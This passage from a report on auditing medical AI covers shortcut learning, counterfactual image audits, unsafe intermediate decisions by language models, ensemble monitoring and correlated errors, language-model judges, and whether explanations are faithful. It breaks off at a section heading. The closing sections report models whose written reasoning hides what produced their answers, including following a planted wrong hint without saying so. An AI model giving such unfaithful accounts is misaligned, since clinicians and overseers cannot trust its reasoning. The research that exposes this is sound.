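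Liu and colleagues suggest watching for more false alarms in deformed hips. If these prove to be a real failure mode, they suggest no longer using the program for patients with deformed hips. Excluding these patients works only if staff can recognise them before the program reads the X-ray, and it could leave them with worse care than everyone else.

### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

The patients with abnormal bones were a hidden subgroup, meaning a group that is not labeled in the data and for whom the program performs much worse. A common cause is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. A program that relies on a shortcut tends to fail on patients who have the feature without the disease, or the disease without the feature.

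Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and the lung collapses, on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 across all patients. Doctors treat the condition by putting a drain into the chest, and some of the X-rays showed patients who already had one. The AUROC was 0.94 when the researchers counted only pneumothorax patients with drains, and 0.77 when they counted only those without. The program had partly learned to detect the drain, so it worked better for patients whose doctors already knew about the problem than for those without drains, who most needed an alert.

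Auditors can test a suspected shortcut by adding or removing the feature and checking whether the program's score changes. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* studies a collection of skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions, but none of the cancers, had a coloured patch beside them. The researchers replaced the patches with artificial skin, pasted patches into pictures of cancers, and compared the program's answers before and after. As a control, they filled in random areas of pictures that had no patch. In a few of those pictures, the predicted risk of cancer also dropped sharply, so auditors can't assume that every change in score comes from the feature they meant to test.

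Often nobody knows which shortcut to look for. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, avoided this problem by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would need. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For all five, networks trained on whole images did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays that showed only the lungs.

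Part of this is legitimate, because fluid and an enlarged heart can show outside the outline of the lungs. But the researchers also trained and tested networks on images with a large black rectangle covering the whole area. The AUROC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Something else in the remaining border must have been correlated with the diagnosis.

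The same test on photographs of the back of the eye gave a more reassuring result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 or lower, close to guessing, with the disc hidden. A hospital can run a similar test on a commercial product without seeing its weights, by covering part of each image. A high score for disease on an X-ray with no visible lungs should prompt questions to the vendor, although a program may also behave oddly because it wasn't trained on images with black rectangles.

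### Images altered until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is a copy of a real image with changes that make the program give a different answer. If two pictures of a mole differ only in the colour of the surrounding skin, and the program classifies one as cancer and the other as harmless, the skin colour must have affected the result.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five programs that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps for the public. They later published the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

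For each program, the researchers trained a second AI model to redraw skin images. They rewarded it for pictures that looked realistic and stayed close to the original but moved the program's score to the other side of its threshold. The model produced two versions of each original, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers discarded pairs that failed to change the answer or had visible flaws. Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of images in random order, without knowing how the program had classified them. They chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma and described, in their own words, every difference they could see.

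The most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The programs generally treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. One program, ModelDerm, did the opposite on close-up images from a dermatoscope, a type of image it was not trained on. The dermatologists also noted changes outside the lesion, in hair, skin texture, brown spots and how pink the whole picture looked. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, explained that a link between hair and melanoma might arise if the training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

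DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness directly. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images by computer, without using the second AI model, and ran the five programs again. A program named DeepDerm gave pinker images lower cancer scores, while Scanoma, one of the apps, gave them higher scores. This matched the results from the counterfactual pairs, and it means that a change in lighting could change a program's answer for the same mole.

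This is good evidence that colour and background affected the answers. It doesn't show how many patients the programs misdiagnosed as a result, and a feature that changed in many pairs may have only a small effect on the score. Relying on such a feature isn't always a fault either, because brown spots, for example, can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma.

A change in the images can also have more than one possible explanation. The background skin was darker in many "malignant" versions, most often for a program trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether that program was responding to skin colour or to poor lighting, though either would be worrying. They could find only patterns that a dermatologist could see and name in ordinary-looking images, so they could have missed rare features such as coloured patches.

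The image-editing models used in audits also make mistakes. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray so that auditors can see whether a program's scores for other diseases change too. The researchers found that programs that check for many diseases used the presence of any disease as a shortcut. But their editor often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. An auditor who didn't notice would blame the program for correctly reporting the enlarged heart. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues try to build editors that change only one feature.

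Hospitals would struggle to repeat the skin audit by themselves. DeGrave and colleagues needed working copies of each program to train the second model, and the developers of several well-known programs refused to share their weights.

### Correct diagnoses reached by unsafe steps

Language models can now advise on a patient's care over several days, and they may reach the correct final diagnosis after giving advice that could have hurt the patient. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026). They used 96 admissions to the heart department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 similar admissions from MIMIC-IV (a database of American hospital records), and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT (a public collection).

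They replayed each case in stages. At every stage, the system received the test results available by then and its own earlier decisions, but never the doctors' opinions. It proposed likely diagnoses, tests and treatment, and recommended whether to keep the patient in hospital. At the last stage, it gave a final diagnosis. Reviewers then scored the potential harm of each decision, including harm from leaving something out, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and counted 2 or more as potentially unsafe. They separately judged whether each decision was clinically acceptable, since a test can be unjustified without endangering anyone.

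The researchers tested seven systems. Five were single models: GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The other two were teams of agents, in which copies of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemma played several specialists and a critic. The researchers tested all seven on the Chinese cases, but used only the four they could run on their own machines for the rest. The table covers the cases in which the system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets.

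| Source | Average stages per case | Cases with a potentially unsafe decision on the way | Cases with a clinically unacceptable decision on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

The differences between the rows are hard to interpret, because longer cases offer more chances to go wrong and the systems differed. But even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those successes. A hospital that checked only the final diagnosis would have missed these decisions. The most common fault in the Chinese cases was omitting an urgent action (42%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%).

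These figures describe potential harm, since no patient received the advice. Nobody scored the doctors' decisions by the same rules, so the study can't show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

The researchers used another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to score every decision. They gave it the patient's final diagnosis and a physician-written guide to the disease, but it was still a poor substitute for physicians. It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while physicians rated 23.5% that way. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.21.

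Chen and colleagues therefore based their main rates on human judgments. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds scored every decision in a sample of 300 replayed cases, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The researchers used the judge model's scores to choose the sample, taking more of the cases it had marked as harmful, and then weighted the results to correct for this. Hospitals can use the same correction when they test only some of the unflagged patients. Inaccurate scores from the judge model make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

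The human standard was also unreliable. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16 on a similar scale. Another panel might have produced a figure far from 55%. The reviewers also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look worse than it was, although they were instructed to judge only on the evidence available at the time.

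A second experiment tested what happens when someone corrects the system. Telling it only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But the system made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within the next two stages after 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the instructions only to reconsider. Staff who correct such a system need to keep checking its later advice.

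### Small groups and untested cases

The hip-fracture audit's most striking result, a 50% error rate in abnormal bones, comes from three errors in six patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the team defined the group after seeing the errors, and a group chosen that way tends to look worse than it is.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that they were looking for possible dangers, not trying to prove them statistically. That is a fair defence when a search finds errors, and three in six are reason enough to investigate. But six X-rays are too few to reassure a hospital. Even if the program had read them all correctly, its true error rate in such patients could still have been as high as 39%.

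Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If auditors compare 20 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the comparisons are independent. Liu and colleagues advise confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample. If 1.5% of X-rays show abnormal bones, staff would have to look through about 6,700 X-rays to find 100 for that sample, though searching the records for a diagnosis of Paget's disease would be quicker.

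No sample size helps staff find a failure that nobody thinks to test for. The Adelaide team had not listed abnormal bones among its groups, and noticed them only because some happened to be in the test set. It could not compare ethnic groups because it had no data on ethnicity. It also left out every hip with a metal implant, 18,981 of 69,344 images, so the audit does not show how the program would read them. The change of file format that caused Toronto's kidney program to fail would not have been on any list of patient groups either, and only silent running revealed it.

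## Can a second program check the first?

Silent running and subgroup tests show how often a program fails, but not whether it has failed on the current patient's scan. A second program can help with that, even when the vendor shares only its program's answers. Staff run one or more separately built programs on the same scan and count how many agree with the first. An answer that several different programs reach is more likely to be right, and a disagreement is a reason for the radiologist to look again. The weakness of this check is that programs can also agree on a wrong answer.

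### Stanford's monitoring ensemble

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built such a check at Stanford University and described it in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. It monitored a commercial program for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the program, but its maker had not disclosed its design or training data. The team checked it with five neural networks of different designs, which they trained to do the same job using 18,370 head scans from a public competition.

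Each checker labels a scan "bleed" or "no bleed". The agreement level is the share of the five checkers whose label matches the detector's, so it runs from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The team tried this on 2,919 scans from its own hospital, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five checkers agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
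| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

The agreement level helps predict whether the detector is wrong. The detector was wrong on 9% of scans with full agreement and 35% of the rest, compared with 20% overall. Scans with full agreement mostly showed either an obvious bleed or a plainly normal brain.

The team then sorted the detector's answers into three groups, based on whether a radiologist should have more, similar or less confidence in them than if the detector were used alone. The cut-offs between the groups depend on the detector's answer.

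| Detector's answer | More confidence | Similar confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 100% agreement | 60% or 80% | 0%, 20% or 40% |
| No bleed | 100% agreement | 20% to 80% | 0% |

A "no bleed" answer therefore triggers a warning only if all five checkers see a bleed.

The value of a warning depends on how common bleeds are. They appeared in 45% of the test scans but only about 17% of Stanford's ordinary ones, so the team resampled the scans to imitate wards where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. It counted a warning as a false alarm if the detector had been right. The published percentages work out to roughly these numbers of warnings per 1,000 scans:

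| Bleeds per 1,000 scans | Warnings on "bleed" answers: detector wrong / right | Warnings on "no bleed" answers: detector wrong / right |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 / 9 | 23 / 11 |
| 150 | 10 / 5 | 11 / 13 |
| 50 | 11 / 1 | 4 / 14 |

When bleeds are rare, many "bleed" answers are mistakes, so a warning on one of them is usually justified. Nearly all "no bleed" answers are correct in that case, so most warnings on them are false alarms. Fang and colleagues conclude that checking "no bleed" answers was worthwhile only at 30% prevalence. That seems too strict, because at 5% prevalence staff would recheck 18 scans and find 4 bleeds that the detector had missed, and many hospitals would accept that amount of rechecking.

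A bigger problem is that few missed bleeds trigger a warning. Of the detector's 592 errors, 532 were missed bleeds. At 5% prevalence, it would miss about 20 of the 50 bleeds in 1,000 scans. About 4 of those would trigger a warning, and about 4 others would get full agreement, a signal to trust the detector more even though it is wrong. The benefit also depends on radiologists correcting every error they are warned about, as Fang and colleagues assumed. Researchers have tested how doctors respond to a rating from three other models in a trial.

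### Why checkers make the same mistakes

All five checkers repeated 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or 23%. If each checker erred independently 20% of the time, all five would repeat about 0.03% of the detector's errors (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), or fewer than one of the 592. The assumed 20% is close to the detector's own error rate on these scans, but independent checkers would each have to be wrong about 75% of the time to produce the observed 23%.

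The simplest explanation is that some scans are hard for every program. Imagine that 80% of scans are easy and each program misreads 5% of them, while 20% are hard and each program misreads 80% of those. Each program still misreads 20% of scans overall. But four-fifths of the detector's errors are on hard scans, where the chance that all five checkers also fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%. All five would therefore share about 26% of the detector's errors, even though no program influences another. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeds, such as calcium deposits.

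Shared training data can add to the problem. All five checkers were trained on the same collection of scans, so if that collection lacked or mislabeled some kind of bleed, all of them would probably be weak at detecting it. The researchers did not know whether the commercial detector had also been trained on that collection.

For two programs, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of shared errors as

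shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If one program errs on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases. If the better program erred only where the other did, they would coincide in 5%, ten times as often.

The formula suggests two remedies, using a more accurate checker or using one less like the program it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested the second remedy by having pairs of language models judge the same true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did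 slightly worse than same-family pairs. A hospital should therefore care more about a checker's accuracy than about who made it.

Commercial programs that detect bleeding differ a lot in accuracy. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three programs on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. The programs' sensitivities were 61%, 64% and 90%. The first radiologist to read the scans had missed 24 bleeds. The best program caught 17 of them and the other two caught 3 each, so either of those two would have been a poor second opinion.

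The products' false alarms overlapped less than their missed bleeds. One product wrongly marked blood 110 times, and 85 of those marks were on the falx, a membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the large veins beside it. The other two products made that mistake 7 times each. Comparing two such products could expose many false alarms even if both miss the same faint bleeds.

Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

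k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and no number of extra models with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

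In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17. No vote among those models could have scored above 95%, because none of them had the right answer to those 17. Chen also proves that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often a whole group fails together, so staff have to count those cases directly. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between the errors of more accurate models. None of these tests was medical, so the exact figures don't apply to scans, but the Stanford results show the same pattern.

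### Asking one program several times

A hospital without a second program can run the first one again to see how stable its answer is. This is useful for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can reach different diagnoses from the same record. It is pointless for a program that always returns the same score for the same data. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement between different programs, because every run uses the same weights and repeats any errors the model has learned.

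A model can easily give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave to the same difficult science question. At least 80% of the answers matched in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but asking them repeatedly does not show which of their answers are wrong.

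In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to check diagnoses made by Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. In most of their experiments, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. The first check repeated the whole consultation five times and looked for a consensus. The second, which needed less computation, ran the consultation once and then gave the same model only the evidence it had collected, without its diagnosis or reasoning. The model rated whether that evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis on a five-level scale, and the researchers converted the probabilities it assigned to the levels into a score from 0 to 1.

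The idea was to accept the highest-scoring half of the cases and send the rest to a clinician. The table shows how many of the accepted diagnoses were correct.

| Cases | One run, scored on its evidence | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 551 patients with seven common acute conditions | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 599 patients with acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| 274 cases from many specialties (225 for the five runs) | 55.5% | 63.1% |

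For the common conditions, the single run did as well as five runs with about 80% less computing. Five runs helped with abdominal pain, where several diseases look alike. In one patient with an inflamed gallbladder, the first run diagnosed only pain from gallstones, while the other four correctly diagnosed the inflammation. The evidence score could not catch the first run's error because the evidence was sufficient and the model had misread it.

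Neither check made the mixed-specialty cases safe to accept, because the model lacked the skill to diagnose them. All five runs were wrong in 31 of the 225 cases. In 23 of those, each run gave a different wrong diagnosis, so the disagreement would at least have warned staff.

The more dangerous failure came with liver cancer, where the model used the records of 181 patients to distinguish two types. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, the share of correct diagnoses among accepted cases fell from 98.9% to 94.5%. It fell to 84.6% when they removed all imaging reports. Several wrong diagnoses recurred across runs because every run lacked the same information, so a hospital that relied on consensus would have accepted them.

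Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest first testing the checks on up to 300 of the hospital's own past cases. Staff use the single run only if the lower confidence limit for the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct is at least 95%. Otherwise they try five runs, and if those also fall short, clinicians review every case. In 200 simulated trials, the abdominal cases moved on to five runs 165 times. The mixed-specialty cases always went to clinicians, even with the target lowered to 90%.

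### Language models as judges

Having physicians grade a program's written diagnoses and treatment plans is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model as the judge, as Nori and colleagues did for MAI-DxO. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested how closely such judges match physicians. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given, in seven studies, to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

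They also trained a judge, PrecepTron, by fine-tuning an open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians', meaning within one point on a five-point scale for the first and last tasks and within 10% of the maximum for the others. The last column shows how often physicians agreed with each other, based on answers that at least two of them had scored.

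| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in difficult published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Treatment decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

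No general-purpose model was a reliable judge across all five tasks, and a model could be too harsh on one task and too lenient on another. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency cases. On diagnostic reasoning, the same answers averaged 74% with Gemini as the judge and 57% with Claude. A vendor could raise a product's reported score by 17 points by using Gemini instead of Claude.

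Earlier research found that model judges can favour long answers, answers written by AI, and answers from their own model family. Buckley and colleagues tested the three commercial models for the last of these biases and found no consistent preference for a model's own answers. They still advise checking for all three biases on each new task.

The protocol has five steps. First, at least two physicians score 50 to 100 answers that range from poor to excellent, because a judge given only good answers learns little about recognising bad ones. Second, staff choose candidate judges, using one that runs inside the hospital if patient data must stay there. Third, they compare the judge with the physicians on cases kept out of its training, read some of its verdicts and test for the known biases. Fourth, if agreement is too low, they fine-tune the judge. Changing its instructions is less dependable.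 Adding five scored examples to the instructions cut one model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Fifth, they report which judge they used and how well it agreed with physicians.

### Who checks the checker?

PrecepTron copies the physicians who trained it, including their biases, and makes mistakes of its own. In one test, GPT-5 was given only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, and it listed three possible explanations, all involving an abnormal heart rhythm. She actually had a hole between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron gave the answer full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest the physicians who trained it may have been lenient. A third model could grade PrecepTron, but somebody would have to check that model too.

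People eventually have to compare the programs' answers with a reference standard, including in cases where all the programs agreed. In a Stockholm study by Järlevi and colleagues, experts re-examined the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or program had marked as positive or doubtful. Nobody rechecked the other 3,517, so verification bias may have made the reported sensitivities too high.

A hospital can detect one kind of shared error without a reference standard. Gorbett and colleagues give two language models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A hospital could do the same with "the record supports a diagnosis of sepsis" and its negation. But two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one will pass.

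Programs can also receive the same bad input. The ensemble's developers note in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues) that faulty data or poor image quality can undermine a program's performance, and that measuring uncertainty covers only one part of oversight. If a scan is labeled with the wrong patient's name, six programs may read it correctly and agree on a diagnosis that is then assigned to the wrong person.

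For everything else, staff can have experts examine a random sample of the unanimous cases with better information, such as a later scan. The sample has to be fairly large. If the Stanford error rates held on a ward where 5% of patients had a bleed, a little under 1% of unanimous "no bleed" answers would be wrong, so a sample of 300 such answers would contain only two or three missed bleeds.

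## Do the program's explanations show how it reached its answer?

Many diagnostic programs give an explanation with each answer, such as a coloured patch on an X-ray or a paragraph of reasoning. These explanations can make good medical sense and still leave out whatever produced the answer. If doctors could rely on them, they could check an answer about one patient without a second program or a biopsy.

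### Heatmaps, feature scores and written reasoning

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of a scan that most affected the program's score. One common method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

Feature scores do a similar job for health records. LIME and SHAP are two common methods, according to *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs them through the program and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk and divides it among the inputs. Under a rule from game theory, each input's score is its average effect on the prediction over all possible orders of revealing the inputs to the program.

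Suppose the average predicted risk of sepsis is 4%. Revealing only a patient's lactate result raises it to 10%, revealing only the heart rate raises it to 6%, and revealing both raises it to 20%. Lactate adds 6 percentage points if revealed first and 14 if revealed second, so its score is the average, 10. The heart rate adds 2 or 10, so its score is 6. The two scores add up to the 16 points between 4% and 20%. With hundreds of inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the average.

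A language model can write out its reasoning before or with its answer. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. Separate software computes heatmaps and feature scores, but the model itself writes the chain of thought, and its earlier words can influence its later ones. Readers can therefore easily take the text for a record of how the model worked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 medical papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain of thought, and found that 14 relied on it as such a record.

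### Plausible or faithful?

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the answer. Suppose a program has learned that X-rays from portable scanners often show pneumonia, because hospitals use those scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. If it flags a patient because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, but its explanation describes a cloudy patch in the lower lung, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation may even be medically correct, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect that the program relied on the type of scanner.

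Barez and colleagues set several conditions for faithfulness. Each stated step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, and the text should include every critical factor. They also want the reasoning to be sound, although they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. No readable text could list every calculation in a large network, so *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

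Language models have particular difficulty explaining how they reached an answer, because they carry out many calculations in parallel while their text can follow only one line of argument. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its internal activity showed that it roughly estimated the total while also doing a more exact calculation. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

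### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that for decisions about individual patients, explanations of this sort were unlikely to bring the staff trust, insight into the program's decisions, and reduction in bias that their supporters promised. They recommended thorough testing as a more direct way to reach the same goals, and warned against requiring explanations before a program can be used in hospitals.

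A heatmap shows which part of an image the program used, but not how the program used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, yet they look almost the same. Similarly, a bright patch over the lower lung could be a response to fluid, the edge of the heart or a wire on the patient's chest. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the program detected pneumonia.

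Heatmaps are also poor at locating disease. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study of seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays, covering ten conditions. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that all the methods were consistently worse than radiologists at finding the diseased area, although some clinics already used heatmaps for quality control. The heatmaps could still have been faithful. If a network relies on the border of an X-ray, as some in *Mask of Truth* apparently did, a faithful heatmap should miss the lungs.

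Other critics add that explanations can be unstable. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an article by Babic and colleagues, who warn that tiny changes in the input can change the explanation. They call users' false sense of insight "ersatz understanding". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a more recent review, still lists instability and limited fidelity to the underlying model among the main failings.

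Even an accurate feature score is easy to misread. *To explain or not to explain?* points out that clinicians may take a correlation for a cause. For example, a sepsis program might give a high score to an order for antibiotics, although the order did not make the patient ill.

That score would be very useful to an auditor because it indicates the weakness that Kamran and colleagues later measured in the first Epic Sepsis Model. The "false hope" argument is convincing when a doctor has one explanation for one patient, but less so when auditors collect many explanations and test what they suggest. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they followed up their altered skin images with a separate test of colour. Testing whether explanations help doctors catch errors on the ward requires trials with doctors.

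### Models simple enough to read

Rudin also distrusts explanations of opaque programs, but she wants to replace the programs. She argues that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, the hospital could use it instead. If it matches the original 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones.

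Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so a model that matches the program's answers may not show how the program reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so ProPublica's model could have reproduced the scores even if COMPAS never used race. An auditor who builds a model to imitate a vendor's sepsis score could similarly conclude that the score uses a factor it does not use.

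Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and her team gained far more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this requirement would exclude opaque models from nearly all high-stakes decisions.

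Rudin's case is strong for risk scores based on health records, and a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor how well a short list of weighted inputs performs on the same patients. Her case is weaker for scans. She acknowledges that deep learning brought large gains there, though she thinks developers can make the models somewhat easier to understand without losing those gains. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) describes an inherent tension between machines that outperform people and explanations that people can understand. Rudin also concedes that companies can earn more from a secret formula than from three printed rules.

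A model with a formula simple enough to read can still perform badly, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did in Michigan. But anyone who had read its formula could have questioned the antibiotics input before the hospital switched the alerts on.

### Removing evidence and adding hints

No one can read a large language model in this way, so researchers test its written reasoning by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. For each answer, they listed up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question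 again.

The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the stated steps did not produce the answer. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the test cannot distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that other facts in the question made redundant. One question described a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells. The diagnosis is Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. If the silver hair were removed from the question, a model could still recognise the disease from the other signs, as a good doctor would.

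Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. That comparison is fragile, because ChatGPT had only about eight wrong answers to correct. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, so blanking out passages did slightly more harm than good.

The results with hints are harder to dismiss. The researchers added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct, and in one version of the test that option was wrong.

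| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

A model trained to follow instructions might be expected to rely on such a hint, and the software that searched for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones. Still, most of the wrong answers came with a medical argument and no sign that the hint had determined the answer. Claude mentioned the hint more often but followed it about as often as the other models, so a doctor would still have had to notice the mention and reject the answer.

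### When the question changes but the reasoning does not

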